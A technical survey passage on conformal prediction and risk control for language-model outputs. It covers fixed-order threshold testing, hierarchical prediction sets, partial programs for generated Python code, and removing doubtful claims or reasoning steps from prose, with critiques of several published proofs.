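| Misses | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The search stops at τ = 2.0 and certifies the four thresholds below it. A higher τ never removes more nodes, so the user picks 1.5, the highest certified threshold. The Bonferroni correction for seven thresholds would allow only one miss, so the user would have to settle for 0.5.

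No correction is necessary because a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad threshold in the order passes. The user fixed the order in advance, so the first bad threshold does not depend on the data, and it passes its test with probability at most δ. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) proves the general result this way. The threshold 2.5 in the table shows why the search must stop at the first failure. It has only 3 misses, but if the search could continue past failures, every bad threshold on the grid would have its own chance to pass.

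In fixed-sequence testing, one unlucky count can end the search early, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points and divide δ among them. In their experiments, fixed-sequence testing certified much less cautious thresholds than the Bonferroni correction, whether it used one starting point or several.

When the sets are nested, the number of misses never falls as τ rises, so no threshold after the first failure could pass. Fixed-sequence testing can therefore stop at the first failure and still select the same threshold as the binomial count.

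### Sets of nodes in a graph

Zhang and colleagues use this search for many kinds of output. They arrange the possible answers in a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, where following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. A node can have several parents, unlike in a tree.

For a question whose answer is a year, each node is an interval of years, and its children are the next smaller intervals inside it. The interval 2015–2017 has the children 2015–2016 and 2016–2017, and both are parents of the single year 2016. The leaves are single years, and the model gives each leaf v a probability p_v. In image classification, the leaves are specific categories, and the nodes above them are broader ones such as "dog".

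A prediction set is a selection S of at most m nodes, and it contains every leaf below them. For a given τ, the method looks for the selection with the fewest leaves whose total probability is at least τ:

$$h_\tau(x)=\arg\min_{|S|\le m}\ |\mathrm{leaves}(S)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in \mathrm{leaves}(S)}p_v\ \ge\ \tau$$

Here, unlike before, a higher τ gives a larger set because it requires more probability. The search starts at the highest τ and works down.

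An integer program finds the selection. For each node v, α(v) is 1 if v is in the selection, and β(v) is 1 if the selection covers v, either directly or through a node above it. The solver minimises the sum of β over the leaves under five constraints:

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Σᵥ α(v) ≤ m | The selection has at most m nodes. |
| α(v) ≤ β(v) | A selected node is covered. |
| β(v) ≤ β(w), for each child w of v | Covering a node covers everything below it. |
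| β(v) ≤ α(v) + Σᵤ β(u), over all parents u of v | A node is covered only if it is selected or has a covered parent. |
| Σ p_v · β(v) ≥ τ, over the leaves | The covered leaves have enough probability. |

This resembles the 2023 program, but it has no nesting constraint, so the solver can treat each threshold as a separate, smaller problem.

The PAC theorem follows from the argument about the first bad threshold. Let μ be the true miss rate of that threshold, so that μ > ε. Its number of misses on the calibration set is a Binomial(n, μ) variable. With the limit k from the binomial count, the probability that it passes is

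$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\mu)\le k]\ \le\ \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\varepsilon)\le k]\ <\ \delta$$

The first inequality holds because a small number of misses becomes less likely as the miss rate rises. (The printed proof has μ ≤ ε at this step, which must be a mistake.) If the threshold fails, the search stops there or earlier and returns a good threshold. The list should begin with a τ that yields the set of all answers, so that the search always has a valid threshold to return.

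The earlier proof needed nesting to carry the count of misses over to τ*. Here the search must pass through the first bad threshold, so the proof can use the count of misses at that threshold directly.

### A marginal theorem that is off by one

Zhang and colleagues also state a marginal guarantee for the same search, with a limit of (n+1)ε misses instead of k. They claim in a one-sentence proof that this result follows from Learn Then Test, but it does not, for two reasons.

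The theorem is false as stated because it allows one calibration miss too many. The standard marginal rule requires the number of misses plus one to be at most (n+1)ε, so with 100 calibration examples and ε = 0.1 it allows 9 misses, while the theorem allows 10. The theorem includes nested sets as a special case. For nested sets with finely spaced thresholds and no ties, a limit of 10 misses gives an average miss rate of 11/101, or 10.9 per cent, which exceeds ε.

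Learn Then Test bounds the probability of choosing a threshold with too high a miss rate, but not the average miss rate over calibration sets. A stricter bound also limits the average. For example, if the miss rate is at most 9 per cent except with probability 1 per cent, the average is below 10 per cent. But with 100 calibration examples, this stricter bound allows only 2 misses.

A direct argument does better, and it repairs the theorem. Let R be the true miss rate of the threshold that the search returns, and let k now be any fixed limit on misses. Take any rate r between 0 and 1. R can exceed r only if the first threshold in the order with a true miss rate above r passes the test. The probability of this is at most Pr[Bin(n, r) ≤ k]. The average of R is the integral over r of the probability that R exceeds r, so

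$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ \le\ \int_0^1 \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,r)\le k]\,dr\ =\ \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

since each of the k+1 binomial terms integrates to 1/(n+1). (If no threshold passes, the system must return the set of all answers, which has a miss rate of zero.)

With the standard limit, the right-hand side is at most ε. The marginal guarantee therefore holds for a search in fixed order, whether or not the sets are nested, as long as the examples are independent. With the limit that Zhang and colleagues use, the average miss rate can exceed ε by at most 1/(n+1). Several of their experiments use 200 calibration examples, so the excess is at most about half a percentage point, which is too small to notice in the results.

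### Other ways to do without nesting

The order in which a rule searches the thresholds matters more than the exact limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the standard marginal rule from misses to graded losses, such as the share of a tumour that an image model overlooks. The rule takes the least cautious threshold that passes, even if more cautious ones fail. This works if the loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that otherwise the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

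*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives the counterexample. Suppose that 50 thresholds each miss 15 per cent of inputs, independently, and that one further threshold never misses. With 100 calibration examples and a limit of 9 misses, each bad threshold has a 5.5 per cent chance of passing. At least one of them passes in 94 per cent of calibrations, and the rule then selects a bad one. The average miss rate is therefore 14.1 per cent, above the target of 10 per cent. A search in fixed order that starts from the safe threshold would return a bad one in only 5.5 per cent of calibrations, because it can do so only if the first bad threshold it tests passes.

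One remedy is to make the losses monotone. For a partial program, this means counting an example as missed at a threshold if the set at that threshold or at any safer one misses it. The standard rule is then valid again and requires only exchangeable examples. But the adjusted count at a threshold is at least as high as the plain count at every safer threshold. A fixed-order search with the same limit therefore gets at least as far, so it never does worse when the examples are independent.

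Aldirawi and colleagues keep the original losses and the original rule, and bound the damage. For losses between 0 and 1 and a grid of N thresholds, the average loss exceeds the target by at most

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2N)}}$$

provided that the safest threshold meets the target on average. For 100 thresholds, D is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration examples and 1.8 with 10,000. Doubling the grid to 200 thresholds adds only 0.4 points at n = 1,000. The user can lower the target by D to restore the guarantee, if the safest threshold also meets the lower target. With 200 examples, D is 12.6 points, so this is impossible for a target of 10 per cent. The researchers prove that no bound for this rule can shrink faster than √(ln N / n), but other rules may do better, as fixed order does for misses.

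One experiment tested the correction on object detection, with a loss that penalises both missed objects and long lists of detections. It used 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a target loss of 0.33. The corrected rule returned an average of 8.7 detections per image, compared with 12.6 for monotone losses and 5.1 for the uncorrected rule. The loss on test images exceeded the target in about 1 per cent of random splits with the correction and 48 per cent without it. The uncorrected rule's average loss was close to the target, and a marginal guarantee allows about half of the splits to exceed it, so the 48 per cent does not indicate failure.

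Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies how stable the choice of threshold is when an example is left out of the calibration data. If leaving the example out raises the average loss on it by at most β, lowering the target by β is enough to keep the average loss within the original target. For monotone losses β is zero, which recovers the standard result. For arbitrary bounded losses on a grid of thresholds, the excess over the target is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. It falls to order 1/n if the loss varies smoothly and its average crosses the target steeply and only once.

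These methods are useful for graded losses, where the binomial count does not apply. For coverage, which is binary, testing in a fixed order is simpler and needs no correction.

### Questions about years

SQuAD is a collection of questions about short passages. Zhang and colleagues selected 262 of its questions whose answer is a year between 1970 and 2020. They gave Llama 3.1 70B each question with its passage and computed the probability it assigned to each of the 51 years. The most probable year was correct for only about 33 per cent of the questions, which is low given that the model had the passage.

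One question was when 7 Lincoln Square was completed. The correct answer is 1979. These are the prediction sets for different limits on the number of intervals:

| Intervals allowed (m) | ε = 5% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1979–2019 (41 years) | 1987–2020 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1979–1980, 1997–2019 (25 years) | 1996–2001, 2007–2020 (20 years) |
| 4 | 1979–1980, 1997, 2007, 2015–2019 (9 years) | 1997, 2015, 2016–2017, 2019 (5 years) |

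All three sets in the middle column contain 1979, and none of those in the right column do. The sets with one or two intervals are not nested, because 2020 is in both sets for the higher error level but in neither of the larger sets for the lower level. A method that requires nesting would have had to include 2020 in those larger sets too, or choose different intervals for the higher error level.

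The standard method, which lists single years, gave 1979, 1997, 2007, 2016, 2017 and 2019. At ε = 10 per cent and m = 4, the structured set combined the last three into 2015–2019, so it had four items instead of six but contained eight years instead of six. The solver counts only years, so merging adjacent intervals doesn't improve its result. In the last cell of the table, for example, it lists 2015 and 2016–2017 separately instead of using the shorter 2015–2017.

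Over the whole task, coverage was generally above the target for both guarantees. The researchers compared their method with a nested version adapted from the one for partial programs. Removing the nesting requirement made the sets smaller at almost every setting, and much smaller for m = 2 and m = 4. Set size depended strongly on ε and m and only weakly on δ.

The limit m mattered far more here than it had for SQL and Python. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's low accuracy. The model spread its probability over many years, often far apart, and a single interval has to include all the years between them. A better model would probably benefit less from extra intervals.

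More nodes do not always make a set easier to understand. For one photograph at ε = 5 per cent, the set was "whole" with m = 1, a category so broad that it is almost uninformative. With m = 2 it was "dog" and "artifact", and with m = 4 it was "toy dog", "hunting dog" and "clothing". *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) found that allowing several nodes instead of one gave smaller sets but made the computation harder. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) eases the computation by first calibrating several classifiers on the hierarchy, then using them to guide an approximate search.

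### Python programs

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to the Python problems in MBPP. GPT-4o mini received the description of a problem and the first lines of the reference program, and had to write the rest. The graph was the syntax tree of its output, and n was 233. As in the results for years, coverage was above the target and the sets were smaller than with nesting. In the two printed examples, one with a single hole at ε = 20 per cent and one with up to two holes at 15 per cent, the partial program contains the reference.

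The method's objective is less clear for code. The years in the graph are competing answers whose probabilities add up to 1, so a total of τ is the probability that the model assigns to the set. The tokens of a program, however, all occur together. Zhang and colleagues give each node of the syntax tree the sum of its tokens' probabilities, which grows with the length of the text and is not itself a probability. They give no separate formula for how this sum determines which nodes to remove. That step affects the size of the sets but not the coverage guarantee.

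MBPP is also easy for the solver because its beginner-level programs have small trees, so each integer program takes very little time to solve. Calibration still takes longer than these solve times suggest, because each MBPP program has its own tree and the solver can't reuse earlier solutions. Dropping nesting usually saved time on the other tasks too. The new method was much faster than the nested version on the year and photograph tasks, and slightly slower only on handwritten three-digit numbers.

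## When several programs are correct

The concert query needed a hole at the grouping column, although the code there was right, because Khakhar and colleagues count a miss whenever the set lacks the one query that serves as the reference. Python leaves even more room for correct programs that differ from the reference. Suppose the task is to double every number in a list:

| | Program |
|---|---|
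| Reference | `return [x * 2 for x in xs]` |
| Model | `return [x + x for x in xs]` |

The model's program is correct, but the set does not contain the reference until a hole replaces `x + x`. If the model had written a loop that appends each doubled number to a new list, a hole would have to replace almost the whole program.

These false misses also affect other programs by lowering the threshold. Suppose that at some τ, the sets for 14 of 100 calibration problems lack the reference, but 10 of those 14 contain a different correct program. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the binomial count allows 5 misses. Only 4 of the misses are real, so this τ should pass. But calibration counts all 14 and has to lower τ until at most 5 sets lack the reference. The system then removes more code from every program.

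### One correct program is enough

The remedy is to ask only that the set contain at least one correct program. Let A(x) be a list of correct programs for the input x. The PAC guarantee becomes

$$\Pr_{Z}\Big[\;\Pr_{x}\big[\,C_Z(x)\cap A(x)\neq\emptyset\,\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon\;\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Methods that return lists of sampled answers already use this target. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) studied it for systems that pick answers from a large pool. For each calibration question, the standard method uses the score of one acceptable answer chosen at random, while Fisch and colleagues use the score of the highest-scoring acceptable answer. That score is never lower, so τ can be higher and the sets are no larger on average. The table compares the two methods at a coverage target of 90 per cent,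 where coverage is the share of sets with at least one acceptable answer.

| Task | Random answer: coverage | Random answer: set size | Best answer: coverage | Best answer: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from Wikipedia | 98% | 1,246 | 90% | 198 |
| Finding evidence for a claim | 98% | 13.8 | 90% | 4.0 |
| Finding a molecule with given properties | 99% | 430 | 90% | 84 |

A system calibrated to a single answer exceeds the coverage target by eight or nine percentage points, and its sets are three to six times as large.

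The new target is compatible with nested sets. If a set contains a correct program, so does every larger set, so misses still can't increase as τ falls. The method of Khakhar and colleagues could therefore use this target by changing only how misses are counted, and the original proof would still apply.

Taken literally, though, the target is too easy to meet for partial programs, because a hole can hold any text. Suppose the model gets the doubling task wrong:

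```
k = 3
return [x * k for x in xs]
```

If a hole replaces the expression after `return`, the user can fill it with `[x * 2 for x in xs]` and get a correct program in which the line `k = 3` does nothing. The set therefore contains a correct program, although the model's only mistake is still visible. In practice, A(x) is a short list of programs that a person or a model has written. Hardly anyone would write the program above, so calibration counts the set as a miss, as it should. Using a short list can only overcount misses, so the guarantee also holds for the full range of correct programs.

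### RisCoSet

Xu and colleagues developed a method for this target, called RisCoSet. Calibration has five steps:

1. For each calibration problem, sample 20 extra programs from the model and run the problem's tests on them. Add those that pass to the list of correct programs.
2. For each threshold on a grid with steps of 0.02, find the partial program that removes the fewest nodes. Solve each threshold separately, without the nesting constraint.
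3. At each threshold, count the problems whose partial program contains none of the correct programs on the list.
4. Convert each count into a p-value.
5. Test the thresholds in a fixed order, beginning with the one that removes everything, and choose the largest that passes.

For a new request, the model writes a single program, and the solver finds which parts to remove at the chosen threshold. This requires no extra samples or tests.

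Tests are a crude way to recognise programs that do the same thing, but methods that only look at the text have trouble with code. Sharma and David (2025) found in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* that leading uncertainty measures developed for prose do not correlate with correctness for code. They identify the step that groups outputs by meaning as the key factor.

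The most useful program to test is the model's own, from which the method will remove nodes. If it passes, the problem can't count as a miss at any threshold, because every partial program made from it has the original program as one of its completions. Extra samples matter when the model's program is wrong, because one of them may be a correct program that matches it everywhere except at the hole.

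### An unnecessary factor

If M is the number of misses at a threshold, RisCoSet uses the p-value

$$p \;=\; e\cdot\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\varepsilon)\le M\big]$$

where e is about 2.718, and the threshold passes if p is at most δ. The factor e comes from an inequality for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use in *Learn then Test*. Such losses do not add up to a binomial variable, and the factor makes up for that.

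Each loss here is 0 or 1, because a set either contains a correct program or does not. The number of misses is therefore exactly binomial, and the probability needs no correction. Quach and colleagues prove this for their lists, where the loss is also 0 or 1, and use the p-value without the factor e. Xu and colleagues' proof for their own p-value also works without this factor. With it, the proof shows that a bad threshold passes with probability at most δ/e, although δ would be enough.

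With 100 calibration problems and ε = 0.1, the p-values are:

| Misses | Without e | With e |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| 6 | 11.7% | 31.8% |

At δ = 0.1, the factor lowers the number of misses the threshold may have from 5 to 4, or from 4 to 3 with the 82 calibration problems used in the HumanEval experiments. In effect, a user who asks for a failure probability of 10 per cent gets a threshold strict enough for 3.7 per cent, which removes more code. The 2023 method has no such factor in its binomial count, so RisCoSet would probably have done slightly better in the comparison without the factor.

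### How much code it removes

Xu and colleagues tested RisCoSet on HumanEval (164 hand-written Python problems), a cleaned version of MBPP (nearly 500 problems) and the introductory problems from APPS (1,000). Three open models generated the programs: DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 (70 billion). The researchers used half of the problems for calibration and half for testing, set δ to 0.1, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

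Average coverage was above the target throughout, and RisCoSet removed fewer nodes than the 2023 method and its greedy variant on all three collections. At ε = 0.15, it reduced removal by 24.5 per cent on MBPP and 20.3 per cent on APPS, compared with the better of the two older methods. It is unclear from the wording whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. If the better older method removed 80 per cent of the nodes on MBPP, RisCoSet would remove about 60 per cent if the reduction is relative, and 55.5 per cent if it is in percentage points.

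On MBPP at ε = 0.1, RisCoSet removed 82.3 per cent of the nodes and reached 92.1 per cent coverage. With the Bonferroni correction instead of the fixed order, removal rose to 87.9 per cent and coverage to 94.7 per cent. With so much code removed on average, many of the partial programs are probably little more than a single hole. The paper's three printed examples, from HumanEval and APPS, look much better. In each, the model's program is wrong, and RisCoSet covers a correct one by removing one, three or seven nodes.

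The method removed less code as the researchers drew more extra samples per calibration problem. They tried 1, 5, 20 and 80 on MBPP, and most of the improvement came from the first five. Qwen2.5-Coder did better than DeepSeek-Coder, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater skill at writing code. The main results all use a limit of one hole, which worked best on MBPP.

Unlike the 2023 method, RisCoSet accepts several correct programs and drops the nesting constraint. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to both changes. The experiment with different numbers of samples shows that the extra correct programs help, but not how much dropping the constraint adds. One could measure that by calibrating the nested method with the same lists of correct programs.

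The 2023 method also has a stricter requirement. Its prediction set must include the reference program, while the looser standard accepts any correct program. Measured by the looser standard, the 2023 method's coverage is higher than the user asked for, so part of the reduction in removal comes from relaxing the requirement. Most users still benefit, because they want a program that works and don't care whether it matches the reference.

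### Skipping some of the tests

Sampling 80 programs for each of almost 250 MBPP calibration problems gives nearly 20,000 programs to test. To reduce this number, Xu and colleagues propose selective execution, which accepts some programs as correct without running them. They adapted it from a method in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) for labelling large datasets with a mix of AI predictions and expert judgements.

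Every sampled program gets an uncertainty score, such as its perplexity, which measures how improbable its tokens are on average. Programs that score below a cutoff count as correct, and the tests determine whether the rest do. The user chooses a label error rate η, the maximum share of all sampled programs that may be wrongly accepted.

To find the cutoff, the researchers test a random tenth of the programs. For each possible cutoff, they calculate what share of this sample is wrong but would be accepted, and add a safety margin. They choose the highest cutoff for which the total is at most η. With about 2,000 tested programs and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is about 3.6 percentage points. For η = 5 per cent, only 1.4 per cent of the sample can be wrong but accepted, so the method can't skip many tests.

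Because some of the labels are wrong, the guarantee is weaker. Xu and colleagues state that the miss rate is at most ε + η(1−ε) with probability at least 89 per cent. For ε = 10 per cent, this is how the method did on MBPP:

| Label error rate η | Tests skipped | Nodes removed | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.0% | 71.8% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 29.4% | 50.6% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
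| 20% | 57.6% | 27.8% | 72.0% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 84.4% | 3.4% | 63.0% | 66.5% |

Skipping tests reduces removal from 71.8 to 3.4 per cent because it weakens the coverage guarantee. When the method accepts wrong programs as correct, some real misses go uncounted in calibration, which results in a higher τ. A fair comparison for the row with η = 10 per cent would be full testing at ε = 19 per cent, which guarantees the same coverage.

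The savings are also smaller than they appear, because the model still has to generate every program. For short Python functions, that probably takes more compute than running the tests.

In the last row, almost nothing was removed and the sets contained a correct program for 66.5 per cent of the problems, so the model's own program must have been right about two thirds of the time. With a perfect detector of wrong programs, reaching 90 per cent coverage would require replacing only about 24 per cent of all programs with a single hole each. If the experiments used the same model, RisCoSet removed more than three times as much code at that coverage level, because the token probabilities are a poor guide to which programs are wrong.

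### A proof that assumes independence

The bound ε + η(1−ε) depends on strong assumptions. The proof considers a problem with N accepted programs and goes as follows:

1. At least (1−η)N of the accepted programs are really correct.
2. Each accepted program is in the prediction set with the same probability p, independently of the others. The set therefore misses all of them with probability (1−p)ᴺ, which calibration keeps at or below ε.
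3. The set misses all the really correct ones with probability at most (1−p)^((1−η)N), which is at most ε^(1−η).
4. This is at most ε + η(1−ε).

The independence assumed in step 2 is implausible. The partial program `return [?? for x in xs]` contains every solution of the doubling task that has this form, and none that uses a separate loop. The set therefore contains either all the solutions with the same structure or none of them. If all N programs had the same structure, the set would miss all of them with probability 1−p, however large N is. Xu and colleagues object to methods that treat the parts of a program as nearly independent, and whole programs sampled from one model for the same problem are not independent either.

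Step 1 does not follow from the labelling method. Candès and colleagues bound the average error over a whole dataset, but the errors can be concentrated in one part of it. They discuss an extreme case in which a model is confident but always wrong on one group of examples. For code, the model might repeatedly write the same wrong program for a hard problem, with low perplexity each time. Every accepted sample for that problem could then be wrong, even if η is small.

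The share in step 1 also has a different denominator. The method limits wrongly accepted programs to a share η of all sampled programs, but the proof needs a limit on their share of accepted programs. If 65 per cent of the samples are correct and accepted, and another 10 per cent are wrong but accepted, then 10 of every 75 accepted programs are wrong, or about 13 per cent.

The measured coverage confirms that something is amiss. If the assumptions held, step 3 would limit the miss rate to ε^(1−η), which is much lower than the final bound:

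| Label error rate η | Limit from step 3 | Final bound | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 19.0% | 17.1% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 28.0% | 25.9% |
| 30% | 20.0% | 37.0% | 33.5% |

The measured miss rate exceeds the limit from step 3 in every row, and by a wide margin in the last three, so at least one assumption must be wrong in this experiment. The final bound held on average, but this proof does not explain why or ensure that the bound will hold for another model or set of problems.

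The bound can fail badly because a single wrong label can hide a miss. Suppose the model's program for some problem is wrong, but the same program appears once among the 80 samples and is accepted as correct. Calibration then counts the problem as covered with nothing removed. One wrong label in 80 is an error rate of 1.25 per cent, so in the worst case an η of 1.25 per cent could hide every miss.

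The relevant error rate is how often the label that decides a problem is wrong. Fisch and colleagues sketch a correction along these lines for cases where an imperfect rule decides which answers are acceptable. They use a small labelled sample to measure how often the best-scoring answer that the rule accepts for each question is actually wrong. They assume that such errors are no more common when the answer scores well, and leave a formal proof for later work.

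A simpler bound requires no such assumption. Let ρ be the share of problems for which the set contains an accepted program but no correct one. If calibration succeeds, the set contains no accepted program for at most a share ε of problems. Any other set without a correct program is already counted in ρ. For a labelling rule fixed before calibration, the miss rate is therefore at most ε + ρ. The user can estimate ρ by fully testing the samples for a separate group of problems.

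One can also skip tests without accepting any wrong labels. A program outside the prediction set can't affect the count of misses, and a computer can check whether a program is in the set without running it. So for a given threshold, it is enough to test the programs in the set until one passes. When the model's own program is correct, this takes one test instead of 80.

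## Removing claims from prose and steps from reasoning

Prose has no syntax tree and usually no tests, so a system needs other units to remove and another way to judge what remains. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) use claims as the units, which are short statements that someone can check one at a time. Their method, conformal factuality, splits an answer into claims, removes the doubtful ones and joins the rest into a new text.

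### A text as a set of statements

A statement entails a text if the text must be true whenever the statement is. "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", but not the other way round. Mohri and Hashimoto let a text y stand for the set of all statements that entail it:

$$E(y)=\{\,y' : y'\Rightarrow y\,\}$$

Let y* be the reference, which can be a single answer or a body of knowledge such as Wikipedia. The text y is correct if y* entails it, that is, if y* is in E(y). A guarantee that E(y) contains y* is therefore a guarantee that the text is correct.

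Removing a claim from a text enlarges the set of statements that entail the text, because a statement that entails three claims also entails any two of them. The empty text claims nothing, so its set contains every statement. The empty text corresponds to a program that consists of a single hole.

### From claim scores to a threshold

Each claim gets a score, and the system keeps those that score at least τ. A higher τ therefore removes more, whereas for partial programs a lower τ removed more. The system doesn't need a solver because there is no limit on the number of gaps and each claim's own score determines whether it is kept.

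The most useful scores measured how consistently GPT-4 repeated a claim. GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and a further prompt is used to classify each answer as supporting, contradicting or not mentioning the claim. A claim scores high if many of the answers support it. Suppose an answer about Lincoln makes three claims, with invented scores in parentheses: he was the 16th president (5), he led the Union in the Civil War (4), and he was born in Idaho (1). Any threshold τ above 1 removes the false claim and leaves a correct text.

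For each calibration question, the system computes the lowest threshold from which the remaining text is always correct:

$$r(x,y^*)=\inf\{\,t:\ y^*\in E(F_j(x))\ \text{for all } j\ge t\,\}$$

where F_j(x) is the text that remains at threshold j. With claims, r is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, which is 1 for the Lincoln answer. The threshold τ is the ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉-th lowest of the n values of r, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 questions and ε = 10 per cent, this is the 46th lowest, which leaves four misses.

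The proof applies the usual ranking argument for the marginal guarantee to r. If the questions are exchangeable and no values of r tie, a new question's r is at most τ with probability ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−ε. Whenever r is at most τ, the text that remains at τ is correct by the definition of r.

The coverage guarantee does not require nested sets because of the condition "for all j ≥ t". Under this condition, a question counts as a miss if the text is wrong at τ or at any stricter threshold, which is the same fix as making losses monotone. Mohri and Hashimoto need nesting only to prove that coverage is at most 1−ε+1/(n+1).

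The guarantee is marginal, but the sets of claims are nested, so the binomial count would also give a PAC guarantee. With 50 questions and ε = 10 per cent, the marginal method allows four misses, while the binomial count allows one at δ = 0.05 and none at δ = 0.01. The difference matters with so little data. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into random halves, the measured share of correct texts had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, although some of this comes from testing on only 25 questions.

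### What GPT-4 had to give up

The researchers tested the method around the start of 2024 on three tasks: short biographies (FActScore), questions people had typed into Google (Natural Questions), and competition mathematics (MATH). They labelled the claims in 50 answers per task themselves, after finding many errors in the labels crowd workers had produced for earlier studies. An answer counts as correct only if it contains no false or unverifiable claim. All figures are approximate.

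| Task | Correct before | Correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 30% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 95% | a tenth for the first 15 points |

Biographies start with such low accuracy because one error makes the whole text count as wrong. If each of ten claims has an independent 89 per cent chance of being right, all ten are right only 31 per cent of the time.

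On FActScore, most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the method did not reach its target by removing every claim from the hard ones and leaving the rest unchanged. Some biographies did end up with no information about their subject. For example, the filtered answer for the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera only expressed uncertainty and recommended a search engine.

In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵. It evaluated all three terms as i, although the middle one is −i, and answered 3i. The filter removed the false step and the conclusion, leaving the user with the correct partial solution i + i⁻²⁵ + i and one power still to work out.

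The experiments are now nearly three years old, and newer models should lose less text at the same error level.

### An error level for each prompt

Filtering at a fixed error level can remove most of an answer. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering at 90 per cent correctness removed nearly the whole reply, while filtering at 63 per cent kept almost all of it.

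Their method chooses a level for each prompt, which is the probability that the filtered text contains no false claims. It uses one part of the data to learn the strictest level likely to preserve at least 70 per cent of the claims, and the other part to calibrate the claim threshold for that level. The user receives both the filtered text and the probability.

The threshold comes from a regression. For a calibration question with required threshold r and predicted threshold g, the loss is

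$$\ell_{\varepsilon}(r-g)=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,(r-g) & \text{if } r\ge g\\[2pt] \varepsilon\,(g-r) & \text{if } r<g\end{cases}$$

At ε = 10 per cent, a prediction that is too low lets a false claim through and adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount. If g must be the same for every question, the loss is smallest when g exceeds the required threshold for 90 per cent of questions, which is essentially the ordinary calibration rule. Cherian and colleagues let g depend on features of the prompt and the answer, and give each question its own ε(x) in the loss. The regression also includes the new question, with a trial value in place of its unknown r.

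The result is a guarantee for groups. Let G be a group of prompts, such as those on one medical topic, and I a range of error levels. Then

$$\Pr\big[\text{no false claim}\mid \varepsilon(x)\in I,\ x\in G\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\varepsilon(x)\mid \varepsilon(x)\in I,\ x\in G\big]$$

provided that the regression includes an indicator for each combination of group and range. (The paper's introduction prints the right-hand side without "1 −", which contradicts its own theorem.) Of the answers that carry a probability between 70 and 80 per cent, between 70 and 80 per cent are in fact free of false claims. The equality is exact because the method randomises slightly at the threshold, and it is still an average over calibration sets.

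The second change by Cherian and colleagues is to combine four claim scores, including repetition and the model's own rating of each claim, with weights adjusted to keep as many claims as possible after calibration. On medical questions at a fixed ε of 10 per cent, the combination kept 39 per cent of the claims on average, compared with 24 per cent for repetition alone. With adaptive levels as well, most answers kept at least 70 per cent of their claims, and the stated probabilities ranged from 50 to 85 per cent. In tests on 500 questions at a time, these probabilities were close to the measured ones.

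The scores were less informative for biographies. The researchers had to allow up to three false claims in each biography to keep 80 per cent of the text with a usefully high probability.

With an adaptive level, the user learns how far to trust an answer, but the answer is no more reliable. At a level of 63 per cent, more than a third of answers still contain a false claim, and many people with a medical question would rather have a shorter reply. A system could offer both versions.

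### Steps that rest on other steps

A step in a calculation may make no sense without the steps before it, whereas each claim in a biography is true or false by itself. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of finding p + q when the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p+2, −17) and (13, q) lie on one line. The model solved it in eight steps. The scores in this table are invented.

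| Step | Rests on | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2 | – | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(p−2) | – | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3. So −3/2 = −9/(p−2) | 1, 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 4. So p = 8 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 5. The slope is also (q+5)/11 | – | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 6. So −3/2 = (q+5)/11 | 1, 5 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 7. So q = −16.5 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 8. So p + q = −8.5 | 4, 7 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

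Step 7 is wrong because the model did not subtract 5. The correct values are q = −21.5 and p + q = −13.5. At τ = 0.5, filtering each step by its own score removes steps 7 and 8, but also step 2. Step 3 then equates the slope with an expression that no earlier remaining step introduces. The method of Mohri and Hashimoto produced this result on the model's real solution.

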